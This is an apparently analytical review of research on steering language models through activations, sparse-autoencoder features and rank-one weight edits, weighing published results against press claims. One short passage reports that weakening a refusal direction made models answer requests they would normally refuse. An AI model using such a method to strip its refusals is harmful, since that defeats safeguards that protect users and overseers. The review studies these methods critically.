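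The percentages are therefore average scores, though both the follow-up and the news coverage describe them as shares of concepts. ScienceBlog's *Peeking Inside the Secret Lives of AI Chatbots* gives the *Science* study's results for two 70-billion-parameter models from Meta as about 80% of the 512 concepts for Llama 3.3 and about 63% for the slightly older Llama 3.1. An average score of 80% could mean that four-fifths of the concepts passed every question and the rest passed none, or that every concept passed four questions out of five.

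Keeping the highest score for each question also makes the test easier than real use. If a fear of snakes shows up at a strength of 0.6 on one question and only at 0.8 on another, both count as successes, even if no single strength works for both. Someone running a chatbot has to set the strength before the question arrives. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that the range of strengths that work varies substantially between concepts, prompts and steering methods. With one method, a small Llama model needed less than a twentieth of the strength that two other models needed. Raj's test was stricter in this respect, because he fixed the strength beforehand.

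The follow-up's results suggest that allowing several attempts per question rarely lets lucky answers through for fears and places. Under the same rule, some badly built vectors scored below 7% on both classes. Lucky answers may be more common for moods, where no vector in the follow-up scored below 49%. A chatbot that is asked how it feels may well sound cheerful or curious without steering, but the follow-up's tables have no scores for the unsteered model. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* documents that some prompts bring out a concept without any intervention, as when a request to summarise an academic paper produces a formal tone.

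The score also measures only whether an answer fits the concept. It does not measure coherence, although Davarmanesh and colleagues generally chose the range of strengths so that the highest would produce incomplete or incoherent text. It also does not measure whether the answer makes sense to someone who knows the subject. In one of their examples of improved steering, Llama 3.3 70B, in the role of a theoretical computer scientist, was asked for a question that had got it hooked. It replied, "What's the NP-completeness of the halting problem?" This sounds like computer science, but it is confused, because a program can solve any NP-complete problem, if perhaps very slowly, and no program can solve the halting problem.

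*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) has a scoring system that would catch some of these failures. An LLM judge rates each answer from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with ratings of 4, 4 and 1 gets

3 / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1) = 2

where an ordinary average would give 3, so a model can't make up for garbled text by expressing the concept strongly. Even this covers only the answer itself. Side effects on the model's other abilities need separate tests, such as those in Yang and colleagues' comparison of steering methods, and the 512-concept score includes none.

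It is also unclear how reliable the judge, GPT-4o, is. In an early version of the preprint, the *Science* team checked its scores by hand in a different experiment, in which steering made a model translate programs from Python to JavaScript. Of the 15 top-rated programs they checked, 14 ran and passed at least five test cases, and the other worked once a stray bracket was removed. This supports the judge's scores for code, where a program either runs or fails, more strongly than its verdicts on whether an answer sounds like Ada Lovelace.

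### What the press offices wrote

MIT News wrote that the team "proved" that its method could find and steer "more than 500 general concepts in some of the largest LLMs". But 512 is the number of concepts the team tried. If each concept had either passed or failed, a score of 80% would mean about 410 successes, and 63% about 320. "Proved" is also the wrong word, because some concepts failed.

UC San Diego used milder wording, "identifying and influencing 512 concepts", though it also gave the number of concepts attempted. "Identifying" may be literally true of all 512, but that means little, because a Recursive Feature Machine will produce a direction for any two groups of prompts. Only a further test, such as steering, can show that the direction has anything to do with the concept.

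The paper's title puts "Toward" before "universal", and the preprint's abstract refers to "general concepts" and "hundreds of concepts". MIT News went further, writing that the method can find and manipulate "any general concept in an LLM". The five classes in the main test are all things that a speaker might be, feel or like. The team also tried other kinds of concept, including human and programming languages, poetic style and political leanings, but a claim about *any* concept needs evidence from the kinds most likely to fail. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* identified one such kind, small features of writing like emoji and punctuation, which were consistently harder to steer than broader concepts with the methods it tested.

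The MIT release also describes turning concepts up or down in any answer. The follow-up uses only positive strengths in the 512-concept test, and its strengths for the older version of the method come from the *Science* study. The percentages are therefore evidence about adding a fear or a mood to an answer, but not about removing one that is already there. The evidence for turning concepts down comes from other experiments, mainly on refusal. When the researchers weakened the direction for refusal, models answered requests they would normally refuse. Both releases present this as a vulnerability.

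The word "hidden" in the MIT headline is also a problem, because the vectors come from prompts that tell the model to play a part. Success with the vector for fear of marriage shows that the model can play someone with that fear, but it doesn't show that the model has a bias when nobody has asked for one. In the release, Radhakrishnan says that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". The results on refusal are some evidence for this. For a fear or a favourite city, the natural comparison is with simply giving the model the instruction that the researchers used to build the vector, and the follow-up's tables contain no scores for that.

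The releases differ most in the caveats they kept. UC San Diego said the researchers had not been able to test closed commercial models such as Claude, and it described success on other open models as something they expected. MIT News opened with ChatGPT and Claude as examples of large language models but did not mention that the researchers had been unable to test closed models. UC San Diego also listed adapting the method to specific inputs as a next step, which suggests that one setting does not suit every prompt.

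UC San Diego's press release was more careful than the preprint on one point. The team had steered a model into giving out Social Security numbers, and the early version of the preprint reported that outside verification services had found ten out of ten to be valid. UC San Diego wrote that it was unclear whether the numbers were real or fabricated. That wording was better, because a number may pass a validity check just by having the right form. The release was less careful about the method's speed, which UC San Diego presented as evidence that developers could easily build the method into standard training. Finding a vector quickly is a reason to try this, but the team would have to train a model this way to show that it works.

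UC San Diego's *Steering AI*, an earlier article about the preprint, had promised "more precise steering". The 512-concept test can't support a claim of precision, because it records only whether a concept appears, not how much of it. In another experiment, the team trained a vector on Amazon customers' reviews of appliances, using the star ratings from 1 to 5 as labels, and then had two small models review 100 ordinary items at different steering strengths. As the strength increased, the average rating moved from very negative through moderate to very positive. ScienceBlog's comparison of the method to a volume knob fits this experiment well. The experiment is good evidence of graded control over one property, averaged over many items, but nobody has published a similar curve for the 512 concepts.

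### Four tokens at the end of a prompt

Davarmanesh and colleagues call existing steering methods "remarkably brittle", and their main example is the choice of token at which to record activations. In Llama's format, every prompt ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header and a line break. The *Science* team recorded activations at the marker that closes the header. On Llama 3.1 8B, this scored 99% for moods, 54.7% for experts and 10.3% for fears. Using the marker that opens the header raised the score for fears to 74.5%, but lowered moods to 72.5% and experts to 36.3%. No single token was best for every kind of concept, and the best overall scored only 61.3%.

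Their solution uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. For each token, the model assigns a weight to every token before it, and the weights add up to 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues reasoned that a token that gives a lot of weight to the instruction ("Personify someone who is afraid of marriage") probably carries the most information about the concept. At each layer, they therefore record activations at whichever of the four tokens gives the instruction the most weight.

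Davarmanesh and colleagues then changed the labels. An instruction to act afraid of snakes affects the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet the original method labels both prompts 1. They replaced the 1 with the chosen token's attention to the instruction, so prompts on which the instruction had little influence count for less. The table shows the scores on Llama 3.1 8B at each stage.

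| Class | *Science* study's token | Token chosen by attention | Attention for token and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Places | 20.0% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| Famous people | 62.5% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

The final method tried ten strengths per question, while the two earlier stages tried six, which gave it more chances to succeed. When Davarmanesh and colleagues gave the second stage the same ten strengths, its average stayed at about 78%, so the extra attempts do not explain the gain. The check also revealed noise in the scores. The ten strengths included the original six, so the best score should not have fallen, yet the score for places went down from 78% to 73%. Something must have changed between runs, such as the model's answers or the judge's verdicts. Differences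 of a few points in the table therefore mean little, but the gains for fears and places are far too large to be this kind of noise.

These results also change the explanation for the method's success, because the choice of token made a large difference whichever method was used. In the MIT release, Radhakrishnan compares older approaches to fishing with a big net and the Recursive Feature Machine to using bait for the right species. Choosing the token by attention, instead of using the *Science* study's token, added about 30 points both for the machine and for the usual recipe of subtracting one average from the other. Subtraction scored 42.1% with the *Science* study's token, 7 points less than the machine, and 74.4% with the token chosen by attention, 4 points less. The machine had a clearer advantage with graded labels, which simple subtraction cannot use. It then scored 94.8%, against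 83.5% for linear regression, a standard method for fitting a straight line.

The new method's results also depend on how it picks a token. Davarmanesh and colleagues choose using each token's highest attention to the instruction on any prompt. In an appendix, they also try the average over all prompts, which seems just as reasonable. With yes-or-no labels, using the average lowers the overall score from 78.2% to 73.1% and the score for places from 77.9% to 52.7%. They compared such variants on the same concepts and questions that produced the headline result, so some of the 95% may come from tuning the method to the test.

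On this evidence, the releases overstated what the method can do. With the published settings, Llama 3.1 8B failed about half of the questions at every strength the researchers tried, and nearly nine in ten of the questions about fears. Some of the largest models, which MIT's press office could say it was writing about, scored higher, but the better of the two Llama models among them still failed about a fifth of the time.

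The releases' claims about what the models contain are better supported. Without retraining Llama or changing its weights, Davarmanesh and colleagues looked for the directions in a better place and found ones that worked for nearly all the concepts. The low score on fears was thus a failure to find the right direction, and most of the concepts that had seemed impossible to steer could be steered. Radhakrishnan already had this result when he told MIT News that language models "clearly have a lot of these abstract concepts stored within them". Citing the follow-up would have strengthened the releases, but neither mentioned it, and both credited the success to the *Science* method alone.

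### Larger models

The follow-up's abstract also overstates its results, describing the improvement as "nearly doubling the number of successfully steered concepts" across model types and sizes, up to 70 billion parameters. The score nearly doubled on Llama 3.1 8B, from 49.3% to 94.8%, but the larger models started higher and gained much less. The next table combines the *Science* results, as ScienceBlog reported them, with those from the follow-up's appendix. The middle columns appear to use the token chosen by attention throughout, and differ in the labels.

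| Model | *Science* study's settings | Yes-or-no labels | Graded labels | Graded labels, three times the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 63% | 83.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 80% | 74.7% | 83.0% | 85.9% |

The full method gained about 3 points over the *Science* study on Llama 3.3 70B, or 6 with more prompts, and about 10 points on Llama 3.1 70B, or 21 with more prompts. These improvements are useful but not close to a doubling. With the original 400 prompts, graded labels lowered Llama 3.1 70B's steering score from 83.0% to 72.5%. With 1,200 prompts, the two kinds of label did about equally well. The main text compares the labels on the 8-billion-parameter model and on Llama 3.3 70B, where the graded ones did better. The comparison for Llama 3.1 70B is in the appendix.

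The table also raises doubts about a general finding of the *Science* study, quoted by UC San Diego, that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". The three models rank that way with the *Science* settings. But with graded labels, the smallest model scores highest, and with yes-or-no labels, the older of the two large models scores 8 points higher than the newer one. The researchers tried different ranges of strengths on different models, so none of these rankings is reliable. Still, the finding may reflect the settings more than the models, since the settings happened to suit Llama 3.3 70B much better than Llama 3.1 8B.

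## Steering through internal features compared with prompting

With the steering methods in the last two sections, researchers choose a concept, such as a fear of marriage, and look for its direction in the model's activations. With a sparse autoencoder, they first extract millions of directions, without specifying what any of them should represent, and then try to work out what each one does. Anthropic made this approach famous in May 2024 with a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Eight months later, a benchmark called AxBench compared this kind of steering with asking for the concept in a prompt, and prompting did better.

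### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs on the activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. For each token, the autoencoder approximates the activations x by a sum:

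x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and b is a constant. Each f is a number, zero or higher, that measures how active a feature is on the current token. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features.

With so many directions available, there are countless ways to write the same activations as a sum. Training favours sums with few terms, because it minimises

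‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where x̂ is the approximation. The first part is the error and the second is a charge for every active feature, with λ setting the price. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The hope is that a feature that is rarely active, and does a lot of the work when it is, will correspond to something a person can name. The description is incomplete, since the approximation accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations but not all of it. In the largest autoencoder, about two-thirds of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

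Training doesn't label the features, so researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active and look for what they have in common. For feature 31,164,353, almost all of these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 texts fitted the label. Texts on which the feature was strongly active fitted very well. The feature was also weakly active on texts about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

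*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects to naming features after their strongest examples. It points out that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" has nothing to do with the bridge. This matters a great deal for monitoring a model through its features. It probably matters less for steering, because steering holds the feature at a high value, where the label fits best.

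A label describes the texts that activate a feature, and it is a separate question whether turning the feature up makes the model write about the same thing. To find out, researchers set the feature to a chosen value α at every token. They also add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so that everything except the chosen feature cancels out. The whole operation then comes to

x ← x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

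If α is 50 and the feature's activation is already 3, they add 47 times the feature's direction. This is a steering vector like those of Turner and colleagues, but it comes from a dictionary of features, and its strength depends on how active the feature already is.

### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

For 24 hours in May 2024, anyone could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and if asked what it imagined it looked like, it would probably describe the bridge.

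Anthropic contrasted this intervention with fine-tuning and with prompting Claude to pretend to be a bridge, calling it "a precise, surgical change" to what the model computes internally. That is a fair description of the intervention, because the researchers altered one direction out of millions and knew which one, but it would be a poor description of the effect. On the same page, Anthropic explained that most replies started to mention the bridge even where it wasn't relevant, and warned that the model might behave in "unexpected—even jarring—ways".

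The demonstration was good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes. But the announcement includes no success rate, no test of other abilities and no comparison with a prompt, so it can't show that steering was better than prompting at making the model fixate on a bridge. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which attempted something similar with an open model, suggests that the result takes careful tuning. It found that only a small range of steering strengths worked well, around half the typical size of the layer's activations.

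### AxBench and the case for a prompt

Wu and colleagues published AxBench, "Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", in January 2025. They tested methods on 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and an LLM judge gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, as in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*.

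Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AxBench, print some answers that they scored in this way. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, a model that was asked for the French for "good evening" correctly gave "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. It received 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency:

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

A model with a "China" feature turned up recommended the Forbidden City when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The answer scored 2 out of 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction. The formula for the overall score would divide by zero here, so the overall score is defined as zero if any of the three scores is zero. An ordinary average would have given the answer 1 out of 2.

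The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Yang and colleagues report that the AxBench team had five people score 30 answers each, and that the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58. Gao and colleagues found a much higher correlation, 0.93, for their panel of judges, but the people in the AxBench test agreed with one another no better than with the judge (0.57). The judge's scores are therefore adequate for comparing averages over hundreds of concepts but unreliable for any single answer.

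Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Methods that add a vector generally did worse, and even among these, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple difference between two averages.

The source of the concepts complicates the last comparison. Wu and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a website that lists features of Gemma Scope, Google's public set of sparse autoencoders, with labels written by language models. To steer towards a concept, the autoencoder method turned up the feature with that label. If the label was wrong, the method scored badly even if the feature steered the model very well towards something else. AxBench therefore measured the features and their labels together. That suits someone who wants to use the catalogue as it stands, but it shows less about what the features could do.

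### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 with a paper whose title ends "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines". They replaced the machine-written labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. If a feature was active on a large enough share of the words in posts tagged "baseball", and rarely active elsewhere, "baseball" became a candidate label. They scored each match with a version of the F1 score that heavily penalises false alarms. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of picked-out posts that had the tag and the fraction of tagged posts that the feature picked out.

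They then dropped rare tags, removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best feature-label pairs for each forum. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas they say AxBench used one strength for all features.

On Gemma 2 9B, features from several of the eleven forums scored about the same as AxBench's reference figure for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. The features came close to prompting on the concept score but remained behind on the overall score, which also covers fluency and relevance. Jørgensen and Hansen write that steering is "still not fully competitive with prompting". They tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, then applied it to a second layer and four more forums, which partly guards against settings that work only where they were tuned. They did not manage to steer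 Llama 3.1 8B well.

The comparison with LoRA favours the autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on the new labels but took their LoRA score from AxBench, which used 500 older concepts, so "on par with LoRA" compares scores on two different tests. Prompting improved clearly with the new labels, which they suggest are simpler for a model to understand, and LoRA might well have improved too.

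The studies also differ in how they choose concepts. In AxBench, the concept is set in advance and the method has to produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen searched a large set of features and tags for the pairs that matched best. The selected features steered better than randomly chosen ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from picking features that steer well. Someone who needs a model to be more cautious about medical advice can't choose a different concept because it has a better feature.

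Later results from Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. They used AxBench's list of concepts and tested a variant that ignores the labels and picks the feature that best distinguishes texts with each concept from texts without it. In a test of 50 concepts on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, neither this variant nor the standard one improved the overall score by as much as 0.1 on the 0-to-2 scale, while steering with the difference between two averages improved it by at least that much.

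Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases in which the judge seemed too harsh. With a "training" feature turned up, a model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the muscle growth that weight training causes, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. With a "Spain" feature turned up, it wrote a code comment in Spanish and again got 0. In a small trial, Danish students were somewhat more generous than the judge, but there was no clear evidence that the judge was biased against any method.

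AxBench's title therefore needs a qualification. The autoencoders did badly partly because their features were poorly labelled, and they can do much better than AxBench found when the features are well chosen. A prompt, the simplest baseline, still beats them overall, even in the reply's results, so the reply's title is also too broad. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge this in their discussion, describing feature steering as "an exercise in *controlled* damage" that they consider mainly useful for research.

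### A commercial tool on a knowledge test

AxBench's score covers fluency and relevance but not whether the steered model retains its knowledge. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a user's request, such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates contrasting examples, finds the autoencoder features that distinguish them and sets those features to new values.

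Sprejer and colleagues tested 14 such requests, from humorous to authoritative, on two Llama models as they reasoned through 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence. The "prompt" column gives results for adding the request to the question.

| | No change | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
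| Llama 3.1 8B: behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B: behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: MMLU | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Accuracy with Auto Steer was about 20 points lower than with the prompt for the small model, and about 13 points lower for the large one. It fell most for styles that are unnatural in an exam. Steering the small model to be "educational and accessible" reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve with four options.

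Some of this loss may come from how answers were formatted. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark it in the required way, and incoherent answers often lacked the mark. They conclude that steering disrupts the reasoning itself, partly because less coherent answers were less accurate. But the correlation was about 0.3, so coherence accounted for only around 9% of the variation in accuracy.

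The comparison with prompting is also less favourable to prompts than it first appears. Sprejer and colleagues write that prompting had the best overall balance, but on the large model the prompt barely changed the behaviour score, from 3.09 to 3.11, so it would be expected to have few side effects. The results show that Auto Steer did a lot of harm for the change it produced, but not that a prompt could have produced the same change without the harm.

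These results all come from one steering strength, the vendor's default. That is a fair test of what a customer would get, but a lower setting might have kept much of the effect and more of the accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this, and write in their conclusion that more work is needed to learn whether the trade-off is fundamental. But they write in their abstract that the work "demonstrates that mechanistic control methods face fundamental capability-behavior trade-offs". Testing one tool at one strength can't demonstrate that, so the critics' abstract overstates its evidence, as some abstracts about steering do.

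### Twenty-three methods and eleven kinds of damage

SteerScope, the October 2026 test suite from Yang and colleagues, fills most of these gaps. It compares 19 activation steering methods with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models as AxBench. Most of the steering methods are tested at 14 strengths. Of the 15 measures, one covers the target effect, eleven cover side effects, and three concern other languages and the training data. The side-effect measures include fluency, relevance, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

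The table shows part of the results for 50 concepts on the smaller model. Each figure is a change on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

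A-PSR is a recent steering method that acts at every layer and learns how strongly to steer at each token. It produces more of the concept than either prompt and beats prompting on AxBench's overall score, so AxBench's finding that prompting beats every other method was out of date by late 2026. Part of A-PSR's training comes from the same machine-written prompts, so in some sense it copies the prompting baseline.

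The two prompts differ almost as much as some of the methods do. The fixed sentence is an instruction to include the concept even if the result makes no sense. The better prompt, written by a language model asked to produce suitable instructions, gets more of the concept into the answers and reduces their relevance only about a third as much. A researcher who compares a new method with a hasty prompt can easily find an advantage that would disappear with a better prompt.

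Yang and colleagues measure overall damage by expressing each of the eleven side effects as a share of its scale and taking the unweighted average. At its best setting on the 9-billion-parameter model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points and had average damage of 0.12, or 12 percentage points per measure. Their main finding, which depends on this average, is that no activation steering method had a larger effect than a well-written prompt without doing more damage. This held on both models.

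An average of this kind can be the same for methods that do very different damage. Suppose one method raises a model's compliance with harmful requests by 44 percentage points and does no other harm, while another loses 4 points on each of the eleven measures. Both get 0.04, though few companies would regard them as equally safe to use. An improvement on one measure also cancels damage on another.

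Yang and colleagues tested how much their conclusion depends on weighting the measures equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and counted how often some other method beat the prompt on both effect and damage. This never happened when the weights were close to equal. When every possible set of weights was equally likely, it happened in 0.17% of draws on the smaller model and 0.08% on the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figures rose to 11.4% and 7.9%. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore find a steering method that suits them better than a prompt, but the finding holds for most other priorities.

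A-PSR has a stronger effect than the prompt but also does more damage, so the finding does not show that prompting is better overall. Someone who needs a very strong effect may accept the damage, and Yang and colleagues count the ability to produce such effects as an advantage of steering.

Some of the older methods might have done better with different settings. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is about halfway through the larger model but more than three-quarters of the way through the smaller one. Raj had found that steering usually worked best near the middle. Yang and colleagues also used each strength setting for all concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each feature but didn't test how much this helped.

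Eleven measures can't cover everything that steering might change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered 67 behaviours one at a time in three open models and measured how the others changed. Between a third and a half of all pairs were linked, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. Most of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model either elaborated more or became terser. A multiple-choice benchmark would not detect this. Comparing the directions of two steering vectors did little to predict the side effects, explaining at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that steering one behaviour often affects a second differently from how steering the second affects the first. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty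 made it less thorough.

### Telling a direction from a disturbance

Raj used random vectors to check that steering did more than disrupt the model. Disruption alone could plausibly reduce a behaviour such as sycophancy, because a confused model may agree with its user less often without having become more honest. It would be very unlikely to make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) set out a fuller check in *SteerCheck*. They tried it on a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, built with Contrastive Activation Addition, in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The procedure would work the same way for a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

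They first measure how much a vector disturbs the model on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with sycophancy. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's word probabilities without steering (p) and with it (q):

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

If a model is evenly split between two words and steering shifts the split to 71% and 29%, the divergence for that choice is about 0.1. Luo and colleagues adjust each vector's strength until its average divergence on the neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11. This makes the comparison fairer than matching the vectors' lengths would, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

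They then compare the real vector with 320 random ones. The real vector shifted the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23, measured as a difference in logits. The random vectors shifted it by 1.12 on average, and none shifted it as much as the real one. Disturbance alone would therefore account for about 26% of the apparent effect, and the rest depends on the vector's direction. Reversing the real vector shifted the preference by 3.90 the other way, which disturbance alone would not do.

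The share of the effect due to disturbance can vary widely. It was close to zero in Raj's tests, and in the experiments of Ong and colleagues random directions changed the scores by only 0.007 on a four-point scale. Researchers therefore need to run the control for each behaviour and model rather than rely on a figure from another study.

Luo and colleagues, like Raj, also built vectors from the original examples with the labels swapped at random. Four of their 320 swapped vectors beat the real one, too many to meet the strict threshold the team had set in advance. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. A quarter of the swapped vectors had a similarity above 0.5. Swapping labels can therefore leave much of the original direction in place, which makes this control harder to beat than it looks and its results harder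 to interpret.

Vectors with a similarity of only about 0.3 to the real one still had 73% of its effect. Many quite different directions would therefore have reduced the sycophancy score almost as well, so calling this one *the* sycophancy direction would be too strong. As in Tan and colleagues' work, the average effect also didn't reflect every question. On at least seven of the 128 test questions, the score moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more.

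Luo and colleagues also ran the test on a vector for switching from English to French, to check that it was possible to pass. The vector passed all the comparisons in both models they tried, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Even a vector that passes may have the wrong label. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A model that has become less sycophantic should correct the first user and still agree with the second. They tested two models with two scoring methods, and in all four cases steering raised the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right. In those three cases, the model seems to have become more inclined to contradict people, which would have looked like a success in a test with only mistaken users.

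The results for the two models reversed when people rated free-text answers to the same prompts. DeepSeek, which had failed under both scoring methods, now gave mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often, with no sign of harm to the other users. Qwen3, which had passed under one method, improved by less than 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Luo and colleagues had planned to extend the ratings with an LLM judge, but its ratings agreed too poorly with those of the three human raters to be reliable.

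## Editing single facts in a language model

Model editing, unlike steering, changes a model's weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Given a statement such as "The Space Needle is in Paris", ROME changes a single weight matrix, after which the model should place the tower in Paris.

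The abstract says that on a set of difficult false statements, ROME "simultaneously maintains both specificity and generalization". Specificity means that other facts stay the same, and generalization means that the model also gives the new fact when someone words the question differently.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

ROME grew out of an attempt to find where a model recalls a fact. The researchers use a procedure called causal tracing, in which they run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they change nothing and save the activations as the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the third, they add the noise again but restore the saved activations at one token and one part of the model. If the probability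 of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carry information that the model needs to predict it.

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The probability of the correct answer averaged 27.0% without noise and 8.5% with it. Most of the recovery at the subject's name came from the feed-forward layers, the parts of the model that process each token separately. Restoring ten of these layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the name, raised the average to 15.0%. Restoring attention at the same token added only 1.6 points. The team concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name. However, restoring those layers recovered only about a third of the probability lost to the noise.

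### Treating a layer as a store of keys and values

A feed-forward layer contains two matrices. The first helps turn a token's activations into a longer list of numbers, which Meng and colleagues treat as a key, k. The second, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the activations. At the token "Needle", the key identifies the Space Needle and the value carries some of the model's information about it.

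To change the fact, ROME needs a new matrix Ŵ that gives a chosen value v* for the Space Needle's key k*, and gives almost the old values for all other keys. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the value the researchers want and the one the layer gives now. C, which the team estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia, summarises the keys the layer usually receives. In effect, dividing by C keeps the change away from directions that are prominent in ordinary keys. The added matrix is rank one, meaning that it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

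Suppose each key had two numbers, each value had one, and C made no difference. If W is (3, 5) and the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), its value is 3. To raise it to 7, Λ has to be 4, and the new matrix is (3, 5) + 4 × (1, 0) = (7, 5). A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its value of 5. But the value for a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles the Space Needle's, rises from 5.8 to 8.2. Side effects are therefore most likely for similar subjects.

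ROME computes the key k* by averaging over several short texts that end with the subject's name. To choose the value v*, it searches for numbers that make the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Without that penalty, the edit might also make the model describe the Space Needle as a restaurant instead of a tower.

### What the first tests measured

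Many earlier tests checked for side effects on unrelated facts, and Meng and colleagues recognised that such tests were too easy to pass. They built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Each comes with two reworded prompts and ten prompts about similar subjects, for which the original answer is true and should not change after the edit. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL, with one edit at a time.

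| Method | New fact, original wording | New fact, reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

These results support the abstract. Each of the two kinds of fine-tuning scored badly in one of the last two columns, while ROME scored well in both and lowered the score on similar subjects by fewer than 3 points. On GPT-J, a model four times as large, ROME lowered that score by about 4 points.

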